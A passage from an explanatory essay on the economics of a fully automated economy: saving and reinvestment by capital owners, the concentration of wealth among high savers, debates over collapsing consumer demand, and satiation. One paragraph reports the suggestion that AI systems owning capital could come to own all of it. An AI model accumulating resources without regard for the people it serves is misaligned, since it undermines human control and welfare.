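| No limit | reinvests 40% of income | reinvests 64% |
| 30 | consumes slightly more than income | reinvests 64% |
| 10 | consumes 2.3 times income | reinvests 60% |
| 5 | consumes 4.3 times income | reinvests 46% |
| 2 | consumes 10 times income | consumes slightly more than income |

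At ordinary returns, a selfish owner with a normal life expectancy starts running down their wealth about thirty years before death. At a return of 60 percent, they keep adding to it until the last two years, because a machine bought today pays for itself quickly. They would therefore invest almost exactly as much as an immortal owner. The old people in the overlapping-generations models consume everything because the models treat old age as a single step, with no later years to save for.

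When such an owner finally spends, most of the machines survive. The owner sells them to people who are still saving and uses the money to buy consumer goods. The savers have to give up some consumption or investment of their own to buy the machines, so the economy's reinvestment rate falls, but only by as much as the dying owners consume.

### Who would start with the machines?

Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the coefficient in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and in 2022, 42 percent owned no shares.

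If everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality in a fully automated economy would rise to about the level of wealth inequality today. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in their homes. Modest houses are not used to make robots or electricity, and the very rich would not want to live in them. Companies own the factories and computers, and the owners of companies are mostly rich.

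Small investors may also earn less on their savings. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now, and the public can't easily buy into them. Trammell later said on a podcast that ordinary investors could still own most of the market, and he guessed that access would improve in the long run. Still, the saving habits of a fairly small group of shareholders would largely determine how fast a robot economy grew, at least at first.

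### Do the rich save more?

Historically, the rich have saved a larger share of their income than the poor (Trammell and Patel cite Dynan and colleagues, 2004, and Saez and Zucman, 2016). It is less clear that the rich set out to save more. Using Norwegian records, Fagereng, Holm, Moll and Natvik found in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* that rich households save about the same share of their income as others, excluding capital gains. Their saving rate is much higher only if it includes the rise in value of assets they keep instead of selling.

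Only some of those gains correspond to new machines. Suppose a company earns $100 million and spends it on a factory instead of paying dividends. If the factory is worth what it cost, the shares rise in value by about $100 million, and shareholders who don't sell have saved through the company without deciding to. But if the shares rise because investors expect higher profits or accept a lower return, the owners are richer on paper and nobody has built anything. Only the first case adds to the reinvestment rate, s. A measure of saving that leaves out capital gains misses the factory, while one that includes them also counts gains that involve no new investment.

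Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, used Mark Zuckerberg as an example. As Meta's controlling shareholder, Zuckerberg could have the company pay out its profits and spend his share, but he prefers to have it build data centres. His household might look ordinary in a survey of saving from income, because nearly all of his saving happens inside the company. For owners like him, the reinvestment rate is whatever remains after the dividends and share sales that pay for consumption. Reinvestment can continue by default, but an owner would have to act to consume more.

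This evidence, like the estimates of η, comes from an economy with ordinary returns, but it suggests that many wealthy people are content to leave their money invested.

### Wanting wealth for its own sake

In the Ramsey model, people save only to consume later, which makes it hard to explain why billionaires keep saving when they already have more than they could ever spend. Christopher Carroll argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that the very rich behave as though they value wealth itself, or the power and status it brings. Economists represent this by assuming that the owner gets some wellbeing from owning capital as well as from consumption.

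Suppose that owning a dollar of capital for a year is as pleasant as consuming q dollars. The pleasure works like an addition to the return, and the growth rate of the owner's consumption becomes

growth = (r + q − ρ) / η

At a return of 0.6, with an η of 2 and a discount rate of 0.02, an owner who cares only about consumption reinvests 48 percent of income. An owner who also values holding wealth reinvests 58 percent if q is 0.12, meaning that owning a dollar for a year is worth twelve cents of consumption.

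In the long run, the reinvested share depends on whether the pleasure of owning or the pleasure of consuming fades faster as the owner grows richer. If both fade at the same speed, q and the reinvested share stay constant. If the pleasure of owning fades more slowly, consumption shrinks as a fraction of wealth and the reinvested share climbs towards 100 percent. If it fades faster, the owner eventually behaves like an ordinary Ramsey consumer. A taste for wealth can therefore raise the reinvested share above 1/η, the limit for ordinary owners, but only if the taste lasts as they grow richer.

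Some people want things that take almost unlimited resources. On Patel's podcast, Trammell mentioned political, philosophical and religious influence, where rivals can end up in an arms race because each needs more than the other. He also mentioned utilitarian philanthropists, who might want to use future wealth to create as many happy beings as possible. For them, twice the resources would do about twice the good, so their η would be close to zero. They would reinvest everything as long as the return was above their discount rate.

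Influence is a less reliable reason to save, because people who want to win an election or spread a religion may need the money now. A rich donor who expects the important decisions to come early in the transition could spend heavily just when investment pays best. The utilitarian may also want to spend early if that could prevent a catastrophe. More money is always useful for these motives, but that alone doesn't settle when to spend it.

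### How high savers come to own most of the capital

Trammell and Patel argue that once almost all income comes from capital, the most persistent savers eventually own nearly everything, whatever their reasons for saving. If they are right, a few owners with unusual motives could matter even if their share of the capital starts small, as long as they save more persistently than everyone else.

They argue that accumulation by the rich has tended to correct itself until now, because it lowered returns on capital and raised the wages of people who had none. Full automation would remove both effects.

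If two owners start with equal capital and earn a return of 0.6 a year, the capital of the one who reinvests 90 percent of income grows at 0.54 a year, and the capital of the one who reinvests 50 percent grows at 0.30.

| Year | Share held by the high saver | Reinvestment rate of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 92% | 87% |
| 20 | 99% | 90% |

Neither owner changes their behaviour. The economy reinvests more each year only because the owner who saves more holds a growing share of the capital. The other owner's share shrinks, but their wealth still grows twentyfold in ten years.

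High returns make this process much faster. The ratio between the two fortunes grows at the return r times the gap between the reinvestment rates, or 0.24 a year in this example. At a return of 5 percent, it would grow at only 0.02 a year, and it would take the high saver 120 years to reach 92 percent.

The same reasoning works for any number of owners. If each keeps a constant reinvestment rate, the rate for the whole economy rises each year by

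change in s = r × variance of s

where the variance measures how far apart the owners' rates are, counting each owner in proportion to their capital. In the example, each owner is 20 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04, and the economy's rate at first rises by 2.4 points a year. If the two owners reinvested 75 and 65 percent, it would rise by only 0.15 points a year. Selection therefore does little in the first decade unless some large owners save far more than the rest.

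Trammell and Patel's argument also depends on some owners consistently reinvesting more than others, as they might because of personality, religion or the rules of a trust. If owners instead took turns reinvesting 90 percent for a few years and 50 percent for the next few, their fortunes would stay close together.

High savers can also lose everything through bad investments. Suppose an asset is equally likely each year to triple in value or to lose four-fifths of it. Its average return is 60 percent, but an investor who puts everything into it has only 60 percent of their starting wealth after one good year and one bad year. Trammell and Patel expect the winners to roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth. Investors who follow it take risks, but never so much that a few bad years would ruin them.

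### Heirs, foundations and the wish to be admired

The thriftiest families of the nineteenth century don't own everything today, even if selection strongly favors thrift. On the podcast with Patel, Trammell attributed this to "dissipation shocks": founders die, and their children squander the money or a foundation gives it away. Patel added that before index funds existed, heirs had no easy way to keep up with the economy, and many failed to invest in the few companies that did best.

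These shocks come about once a generation, which at ordinary returns is frequent enough to stop selection. After thirty years at a 5 percent return, an owner who reinvests 90 percent has 1.8 times as much as an equally rich owner who reinvested half. An heir who wastes 45 percent of the fortune cancels that lead. At a 60 percent return, the same difference in saving produces an elevenfold lead in ten years, and an heir would have to waste 91 percent to cancel it. Few of the largest owners would also die in the first ten years of a boom.

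The boom can't last for many generations. Thirty years of growth at 0.54 a year would make the capital stock about ten million times larger, and land or energy would almost certainly run short before then. Returns would fall and selection would slow again. By then, the distribution of ownership might be very hard to reverse, because an heir who had spent a fortune would have no wages with which to rebuild it.

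Foundations would slow reinvestment less than they do today. American law requires many of them to spend 5 percent of their assets a year. At a return of 5 percent, that uses up everything they earn, so they can't grow. At a return of 60 percent, a foundation that spent the minimum would reinvest 92 percent of its income. Trammell and Patel call the rule close to meaningless at such returns. They expect a growing share of income to go to foundations that commit to spending slowly, and to families who use trusts to keep their descendants from spending inherited wealth quickly.

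On the same podcast, Imas objected that people don't usually behave this way. He said most rich people accumulate wealth to buy things or to be admired by their peers and community, and gave the example of industrialists who built libraries. He agreed that somebody who wanted only more wealth would act as Patel described. When Patel and Trammell replied that a few exceptions might be enough, Imas said he had no answer.

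He is probably right about most owners, and this matters at the start, when typical owners still hold most of the capital. But whether a wish to be admired leads to spending depends on what people admire. An ambitious owner will pay for libraries and parties if people admire those, but if they admire the size of a fortune or a company, the owner has to reinvest at least as fast as their rivals to keep their rank. The founders of technology companies seem to care about both.

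The exceptions are also unlikely to be tiny. Patel pointed to Elon Musk, by far the richest person in the world, who talks about building machinery on the Moon. A founder who wants to build things and already holds a large share of the capital can affect the economy's reinvestment rate without decades of selection. In the short run, the views of the few dozen largest shareholders therefore matter more than the slow rise of unusually patient families.

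### Owners who never die, and owners who are not human

If medicine greatly extended life, fewer fortunes would pass to heirs. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi criticises Trammell and Patel for discussing inheritance taxes in a world where he would expect AI to have cured ageing. Longer lives would remove the most common shock that dissipates fortunes, and so strengthen selection in favour of owners who save. They would affect each owner's saving much less, because at a return of 60 percent an owner with thirty years left already reinvests nearly as much as one who will live for ever.

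The owners might also include AI systems. On the podcast, Patel suggested that competition would favour AIs, or firms run by them, that reinvested more and had no interest in human services. *Dos Capital* argues that if the law let AIs own capital, they would end up with all of it, because the best returns would go to whichever AIs were trying to get them. Such an owner would be an extreme case of the high saver. It could have a reinvestment rate of nearly 100 percent and no heirs, and if it didn't care about consumption, the 1/η limit would not apply to it.

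All of this assumes that property rights would survive such a change, which thezvi doubts. He expects that if voters kept control of the government, they would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, even though they expect it to reduce saving and slow growth. They also discuss a rule that would make every rich person spend a minimum amount each year, as foundations must now. If the minimum were half of income, the fortune of the owner who wanted to reinvest 90 percent would grow no faster than that of the owner who reinvested 50 percent, and the economy's reinvestment rate would stay at 50 percent.

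## Who would buy the output if wages collapsed?

Most households pay for what they buy out of wages. If machines did all the work, the people who now buy most cars, meals and holidays might no longer be able to afford them. Companies might then see no reason to build more factories, however good the robots were, and even owners who saved most of their income would find little worth investing in.

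Martin Ford, who writes about automation, made this argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel*. In a passage that Imas quotes, he reasons that the people who depend on jobs for income are also the people who buy the products, so an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines have taken enough jobs.

Imas illustrates the idea with a parable about an island where a hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to ten owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle and nobody builds more.

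### A fictional crisis and the real labour share

*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, makes a version of this argument in an imaginary memo from June 2028. The firm presented it as a scenario, not a prediction. It may have helped push down share prices in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, and their profits rise. The workers take worse jobs and push down wages in those jobs too. One product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. As people spend less, companies protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff, in a loop "with no natural brake".

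In this scenario, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer purchases, so a 2 percent fall in office employment lowers discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, shares have fallen 38 percent from their peak, and workers' share of output has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. Lower interest rates don't help much because they give companies no reason to rehire people whose work AI can do for $200 a month.

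The actual labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is at a record low in the United States. It fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The Commerce Department separately measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026), and 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

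AI can't explain most of this decline. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share was already down to between 54 and 57 percent for most of the period since 2010. Wages haven't collapsed either. Hourly pay after inflation fell by only 0.1 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

### Investment is spending too

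Citrini's memo uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that no such output exists, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody. If a cluster of computers does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owners receive the income. They consume some of it and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment. A company that builds a data centre buys steel, chips and labour, which supports output just as much as household shopping does.

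Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, makes the same point with the national accounts:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

If output rises, at least one item on the right has to rise too. In Citrini's example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million. The AI suppliers gain $15 million in sales, and the company's owners gain $15 million in profit if its sales hold up. If workers cut consumption by 90 cents for each dollar they lose, and the people who gain spend 20 cents of each extra dollar on consumption, workers consume $27 million less and the others consume $6 million more. Investment then has to rise by $21 million to keep total spending the same.

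By the same calculation, if the labour share of the whole economy fell from 56 to 46 percent, consumption would fall by 7 percent of output. AI capital spending was about 2 percent of output when the memo appeared, according to Citadel Securities. To fill the gap with investment alone, companies would need a boom several times larger than that.

The accounts don't guarantee this boom, because they also balance in a depression. When people try to save more than companies want to invest, sales fall, companies cut production, and incomes drop until people can save only as much as companies invest. National accounting rules out rising output with falling spending, but not a fall in both, and Citrini's story does include a recession from 2027.

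Consumption can collapse while investment booms, as a Russian economist argued more than a century ago. Albrecht also objects that the memo needs both to happen at once, which he sees as a contradiction.

### Machines to make machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued from 1894 onwards that an economy could keep expanding while its people consumed less and less. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes his most extreme example to attack it. Tugan-Baranovsky imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one, who kept all the machines running. If the capitalists wanted to consume less, the economy would produce fewer consumer goods and more coal and iron, which would go into producing still more coal and iron until the minerals ran out. Nothing would go unsold, because each year's production would use up the previous year's output.

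Suppose owners have 100 units of capital and earn a net return of 0.6. They produce 60 units a year after replacing worn-out machines, consume 30 and invest 30. If they instead consume 20 and invest 40, total spending is still 60. A year later they have 140 units of capital, which produce 84, so they can consume 20 again and invest 64. Total spending has risen by 40 percent even though consumption has fallen by a third. Von Neumann's growth model is the extreme case, in which all output goes back into production, so Tugan-Baranovsky was right that such an economy is possible.

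In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), the Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg asked whom all this production was for. She called an economy that built machines only to build more machines a "merry-go-round in thin air". She also pointed out that Tugan-Baranovsky's only real proof was a table of figures adapted from Marx, and wrote that growth in such a table can continue for as long as the ink and paper last.

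Bukharin disagreed with Luxemburg's view that a purely capitalist economy could never grow, but he shared her objection to Tugan-Baranovsky. If coal and iron served only to produce more coal and iron, he wrote, the last worker might as well sit idle. If they also went to textile mills and breweries, the capitalists would have far more consumer goods than they could use. He added that mining the extra coal would require new workers, who would need food and clothes. This point doesn't apply to a self-expanding robot economy, where machines do the mining.

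The question of what the production is for is harder to dismiss. Luxemburg considered whether capitalists might be producing for themselves, and rejected the idea because they can't accumulate what they consume. That is true within a single year, but over a longer period an owner can invest now to consume more later, as in the Ramsey model. Other owners might want the machines themselves, or the power that comes with owning them. A robot economy needs somebody who wants the machines or their future output, but that person doesn't have to be a wage earner.

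### How far could demand fall?

Imas built a model to find out how much wages would have to shrink before output shrank too. Companies in it produce only what people buy. Each group has a marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar of income that it spends on consumption, which is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. People also do some baseline spending, B, that doesn't depend on their current income. If m is the average propensity to consume, with each group counted in proportion to its share of income, and there is no investment, output is

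Y = B + mY, or Y = B / (1 − m)

In the numerical example, advanced AI reduces the labour share from 60 to 5 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Average propensity to consume (m) | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption (B) | 38 | 40 |
| Output (Y) | 100 | 52 |

Output falls by about 48 percent, even though the economy could produce far more than before. Each dollar of baseline spending used to support $2.63 of output because it became income for workers, who spent most of it again. Now most of that dollar goes to owners, who spend little of it, so it supports only $1.31.

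The result also depends on how people respond to cheaper goods. In the example, prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40. If people doubled their baseline consumption, output would stay at about 100 with a labour share of 5 percent. If they slightly more than doubled it, output would not fall even if wages fell to zero.

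The American economy since 2000 offers a rough check. With the same propensities and no change in baseline consumption, the fall in the labour share from 63.9 to 52.8 percent would have cut output by 18 percent. Output has instead grown a great deal, so other spending must have more than offset the effect. But the labour share fell over a quarter of a century, and full automation might happen much faster.

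Imas describes the absence of investment as a strong assumption, and relaxes it in a second example. Before automation, companies invest 15 percent of output, and their capital is worth three years of output. The results he reports match a baseline consumption of 23, which gives these figures:

| | Before | After, if output stays at 100 | After, if companies still invest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline consumption | 23 | 23 | 23 |
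| Consumption out of income | 62 | 23.5 | 8.8 |
| Investment | 15 | 53.5 | 5.6 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 37 |

To keep output at 100, companies would have to invest more than half of it. Imas calls this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Otherwise weak sales discourage investment, the capital stock shrinks, and the economy settles at a little over a third of its former size.

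### Would self-reproducing machines provide enough projects?

Imas is surely right about an ordinary economy. His example starts with capital worth 300, and the original investment of 15 a year just replaces what wears out. Raising investment to 53.5 would make the capital stock grow by almost 13 percent a year. With a fixed number of workers, the return on further investment would soon collapse.

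A self-expanding robot economy could keep this up for much longer, because it would build the robots along with the factories. At full output, the owners in the example would earn about 27 percent a year on their capital. At that return, a Ramsey owner with an η of 2 and a discount rate of 0.02 would want to expand by about 12 percent a year, almost exactly enough to fill the gap in demand. Binder's estimates of the return in a fully automated American industry are about twice as high. The projects needed to fill the gap would be mines, power stations and more robot factories.

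Owners in the Ramsey model spend all their income on goods or machines, and both kinds of spending add to demand. Total spending can fall short only if owners prefer to hold money in another form, such as bank deposits or government bonds. They have little reason to do this if they expect to earn 27 percent from a robot factory, but they do have a reason if they expect the factory to stand idle.

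Whether the factory stands idle depends partly on other owners, because in a fast-growing robot economy most factories would sell to people building other factories. If investors expected growth, their orders would keep the machines busy. If they expected a slump, they would cancel their orders, and the resulting idleness would seem to confirm their forecast. The same technology and the same people could therefore produce either outcome in the table.

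Some owners could escape this trap on their own. A company that owned mines, steelworks and robot factories could use its own output to expand, without waiting for customers. A slump would also make consumption very cheap, because idle machines could produce extra goods at little cost. Any owner who still wanted a bigger house could have it built for almost nothing. A slump would therefore last only if owners wanted hardly anything more, now or later, or valued financial wealth too much to spend it.

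### Automation when interest rates can't fall far enough

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, April 2026) models an economy with workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who own all the capital and value wealth in this way as well as consumption. Machines can do some tasks and people do the rest. When AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do, capital's share of income rises by the same amount.

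Because workers spend exactly what they earn, the capitalists' income has to equal the capitalists' own spending on consumption and investment. This gives a simple formula:

output = capitalists' spending / capital's share of income

If capitalists spend 40 and receive 40 percent of income, output is 100. If their share rises to 43 percent while the central bank keeps the real interest rate constant, their spending in the model stays at 40. Output then falls to 93, even though the economy could produce 10 percent more than before. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity. Each company that replaces workers cuts its own costs but also reduces demand for other companies' products.

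If capital received 95 percent of income and capitalists still spent only 40, output would fall to 42. Fornaro and Wolf do not take their model nearly this far, but the loss is similar to those in Imas's examples. By then, wages would matter little for demand. In a fully automated economy without taxes or foreign trade, output would equal whatever the owners chose to consume and invest.

The outcome is very different if the central bank changes interest rates to keep everybody employed. Companies then invest heavily in the machines they need for the newly automated tasks, and output gradually rises by 10 percent. Workers' consumption falls at first but later recovers and overtakes its old level, because 57 percent of 110 is more than 60 percent of 100. (If their share fell to 5 percent, output would have to grow twelvefold before they earned as much as before.)

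In this version, the natural rate of interest first rises and then falls. The natural rate is the real interest rate at which total spending matches what the economy can produce at full employment. During the investment boom, the central bank has to raise interest rates to keep high spending from overheating the economy. Once companies have finished building, they need few new machines, and workers, who now receive a smaller share of income, don't consume enough to make up for the drop in investment. The natural rate then falls below where it started.

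The natural interest rate may fall further than the central bank can cut its own rate, because people would rather hold cash than lend at a rate far below zero. In one simulation, Fornaro and Wolf assume that capital yields 5.5 percent and safe bonds about 0.5 percent. After the boom, the natural rate on bonds becomes negative, the central bank's rate gets stuck at zero, and employment and investment stay too low.

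In the first years of automation, the central bank may have to choose between high inflation and high unemployment, even though productivity is growing quickly. When machines take over some tasks, companies will keep employing everyone only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise for real wages to fall.

Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump, and their model suits partial automation better than a self-expanding robot economy. In it, the investment boom ends because people still do more than half the tasks, so extra machines become less and less useful. If machines could do everything, the boom would continue until land, energy or the owners' desires ran out, so a shortage of demand would come at the end of the expansion, if at all. Fornaro and Wolf also note that faster long-run growth might raise demand by encouraging capitalists to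 invest and consume more.

### Subsidies, dividends and the cost to growth

Fornaro and Wolf recommend that governments support low interest rates with employment subsidies or labour tax cuts. A subsidy makes workers cheaper to employ, which holds down prices, and raises their incomes, which supports demand. In the model, capitalists pay for the subsidy through a tax that doesn't depend on how much they invest.

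If people did 57 percent of the tasks, a subsidy of 5 percent of the wage bill would bring their share of income back to 60 percent. If they did only 5 percent of the tasks, the subsidy would have to cover 92 percent of the wage bill. At that point it would be simpler to give people the money directly, and if nobody had a job, there would be no wages to subsidise.

Imas prefers to spread the ownership of capital, for example through a public investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's already does. He suggests that people should not be able to sell their stakes, since some would lose them through bad luck or fraud and have no wages to fall back on. Citizens could spend some of the dividend and invest the rest. Such a fund would address both weak demand and the young's lack of income to save in the overlapping-generations models.

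The effect of supporting people without wages on investment depends on whether machines are standing idle. Fornaro and Wolf find that a wage subsidy encourages investment in a slump, because companies can sell more. At full employment it reduces investment, because workers consume output that companies would otherwise have used to build machines. In a booming robot economy, support for people without wages would therefore slow growth somewhat.

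Taxing owners to support consumption need not slow growth much. Suppose a government taxes 10 percent of net output and divides it equally among its citizens, who consume it all. If capital returns 60 percent a year, the tax leaves owners with 54 percent. With an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 2 percent, they would expand their capital by 35 percent a year instead of 39 percent. In an economy the size of America's in 2025, each person would receive about $7,500 in the first year, and the payment would double roughly every two years.

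### What a lasting collapse would require

According to Citadel Securities, AI could cause a lasting fall in demand only if adoption sped up sharply, machines replaced nearly all workers, computing power could expand without limit, investment absorbed very little of the extra profit, and governments did nothing. The firm considers this combination very unlikely. A self-expanding robot economy would meet some of these conditions by definition but make others harder to meet.

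The conditions about technology are the easiest to accept. Citadel Securities argues that companies usually adopt new technology slowly, and that a rush to automate would make computing so expensive that people would remain cheaper for many tasks. This may well describe the next few years, but the argument is weaker once machines can build more computers and power stations without human help.

Albrecht argues that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that AI is 100 times better than people at writing software and 10 times better at caring for patients. An hour that AI spends on care saves people ten hours of care work but gives up software that would take them 100 hours to write, so it makes sense to leave some of the care to people. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is a good reason to expect that people could find something useful to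 do.

It doesn't ensure that they would earn a living from it. At Binder's prices, a robot body and its share of a server cost about $33,000. To earn its owner a 60 percent annual return while working nearly every hour, the robot has to bring in about $2.30 an hour, plus the cost of wear and electricity. Nobody would pay a person much more than that for the same work. As robots became cheaper, wages would fall further, except in jobs where customers insisted on a human. A collapse in wages is therefore quite plausible under full automation.

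Albrecht also disputes Citrini's claim that the downward spiral has no brake. He says falling prices act as one, because when a service becomes cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left for other things. This works well when the price of one service falls, but less well when most wages fall at the same time, because people's debts stay the same size. Citrini's memo describes careful borrowers who took out mortgages based on salaries that later disappeared. Cheaper software would not help them much with their monthly payments.

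A temporary slump is easier to imagine than a permanent one, and the risk might be greatest before full automation. If AI replaced office workers while construction still depended on people, millions of households could lose their incomes before companies were able to build much faster. Profits would be high, but a shortage of electricians could delay the power stations and factories that companies might have spent those profits on. Demand could then fall as Citrini describes, even if the economy later grew very quickly.

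Once machines could do the building too, a lasting collapse in demand would require owners to turn down returns of perhaps 60 percent a year and not spend the money on consumption either. Some might do so if they expected war or confiscation, or if they already had everything they wanted. But nearly all large owners would have to do the same. If a minority kept investing, their companies would grow while the others did not, and their orders would soon make up most of the demand.

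Governments would also have to stand by while factories lay idle and voters went without incomes. Citadel Securities expects democracies to step in long before that. The American government could be slower to act, according to Citrini's memo, because it relies mainly on taxes on wages and would lose revenue just when more people needed help. But a government that can borrow or create money can act before it rewrites the tax code, and extra spending would be unlikely to cause much inflation while so many machines were idle.

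Citizens could still become destitute even if output didn't collapse. In Tugan-Baranovsky's economy, owners invest, factories run at full capacity, and total output rises every year. People with no capital or wages would get nothing from this growth unless somebody chose to share it with them.

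## Would people run out of things they want machines to make?

A factory is worth building only if somebody will want what it makes, so satiation could slow a robot economy even if the machines worked perfectly. The effect depends on what people have enough of. Someone who has enough light will spend the money on something else. Someone who has enough of everything machines make might want only what people provide, such as a concert by human musicians, and would have little use for more factories. Someone who has enough wealth doesn't want to own more of anything. This differs from having enough goods, since a billionaire with enough houses and cars can easily still want more wealth.

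### Enough light

Artificial light is the standard example of satiation in a single good. Imas borrows it from the economist Luis Garicano. In 1800, lighting a home cost a day's wage, and by the 1990s the price had fallen 40,000-fold. People didn't buy 40,000 times as much light, because a room needs only so much, and lighting shrank to a tiny part of the economy.

British records show that this took a very long time. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) estimates the price and use of lighting over three centuries. The amounts below are in year-2000 pounds, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

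| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours used per person | Share of income spent on light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3.1 million | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13 million | 0.2% |

If a wax candle gives about 13 lumens, the average Briton in 1800 used as much light in a year as one candle gives in 85 hours. By 2000, annual use equalled the light of 114 candles burning day and night all year.

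In these figures, the price of light fell about 3,200-fold. Even between the 1300s and 2023, it fell only 16,000-fold, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*. But incomes also rose almost tenfold after 1800, so the price fell about 31,000-fold relative to income, which is close to Garicano's number. People responded by using about 12,000 times as much light per person, and they spent a larger share of their income on it in 1900 than in 1800.

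Demand for light eventually became less responsive to income. In the 1880s, a 1 percent rise in income led people to use about 3.3 percent more light. By 1950 the increase was about 1 percent, and by 2000 it was 0.3 percent. Fouquet and Pearson warn that their statistical method may have produced some of this pattern, though the pattern broadly matches the raw figures. They suggest that demand surged in the nineteenth century because good lighting let people work, study and socialise at night, whereas a little light had been useful only for chores.

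### Goods that nobody has invented yet

When people have enough light, they spend their money on other things, including many that didn't exist when light was expensive. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They might have predicted that people would end up spending nearly all their money on songs, because herders would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until everyone had plenty, while a song would always need a singer. A thousand years later, people still spend almost all their money on other things, because cars and smartphones offer what no number of horses could.

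Trammell's example of a society that consumes only horses also shows how growth figures can mislead. He told Epoch AI, a research institute, that extra horses bring its people closer to a ceiling of wellbeing that is below what a middle-class American enjoys. Yet a measure of output that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles would eventually rank this society as richer than modern America. Binder's estimates measure growth in physical output, so they don't show how much people would want more of it.

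In one of Trammell's formulas, the wellbeing that people get from machine-made goods is

N × (1 − e^(−K/N))

where K is the quantity of goods and N is the ceiling, which rises as people invent new ones. If K is five times N, another unit is worth 0.7 percent as much as the first. Doubling K alone cuts that to 0.005 percent. If N doubles too, it stays at 0.7 percent. Whether people run out of wants therefore depends on a race between production and invention, and in a robot economy machines could do the inventing as well.

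The supply of computing can grow faster or slower than the valuable uses for it. Trammell joked on Patel's podcast that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, means people run out of uses for computing so fast that its value halves every 18 months. Patel added that the share of the economy spent on computing had been falling despite an enormous increase in the number of transistors. But he said that by June 2026 an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better AI models had given people more valuable uses for it.

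Imas also doubts that people would ever have enough of everything. Earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and he expects AI to create new things to buy, such as treatments that extend life.

### How much would the world need?

Even without new inventions, most people are far from having enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or about 3.3 doublings.

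The economy would need slightly more output if it kept investing. Binder expects output to double every 20 months if owners reinvest half of it. Consumers today get about four-fifths of output, so if they got only half, output would have to rise 16-fold for them to have ten times as much. That takes four doublings, or six years and eight months. The first doubling would be slower because the right factories don't exist yet, which fits Binder's view that everyone could live this well "within a decade or so" of full automation. He leaves out things that only become affordable once production is cheap, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

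These needs would keep factories busy only if the people who had them could pay. If a small group owned the machines and shared little, its members might have all the goods they wanted long before the rest of the world had enough. Even if everyone shared in the output, these needs would eventually be met. After reaching the wealthy American's standard, an economy that doubled every 20 months would take only 11 more years to grow a hundredfold. By then, continued demand would depend on new goods, or on wants with no obvious limit.

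### When would people spend most of their money on each other?

Human-intrinsic services are services whose buyers want a human to perform them, such as live music or some kinds of care. In the Forethought essay, Trammell shows that people could end up spending nearly everything on these services even if they care about them only mildly. Suppose each person's wellbeing is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

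where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine goods can add up to 10 units of wellbeing and human services at most 1. But machines can multiply while the number of people stays the same. With L fixed at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of one more unit | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 9% |
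| 2 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 8 | 0.003 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99% |

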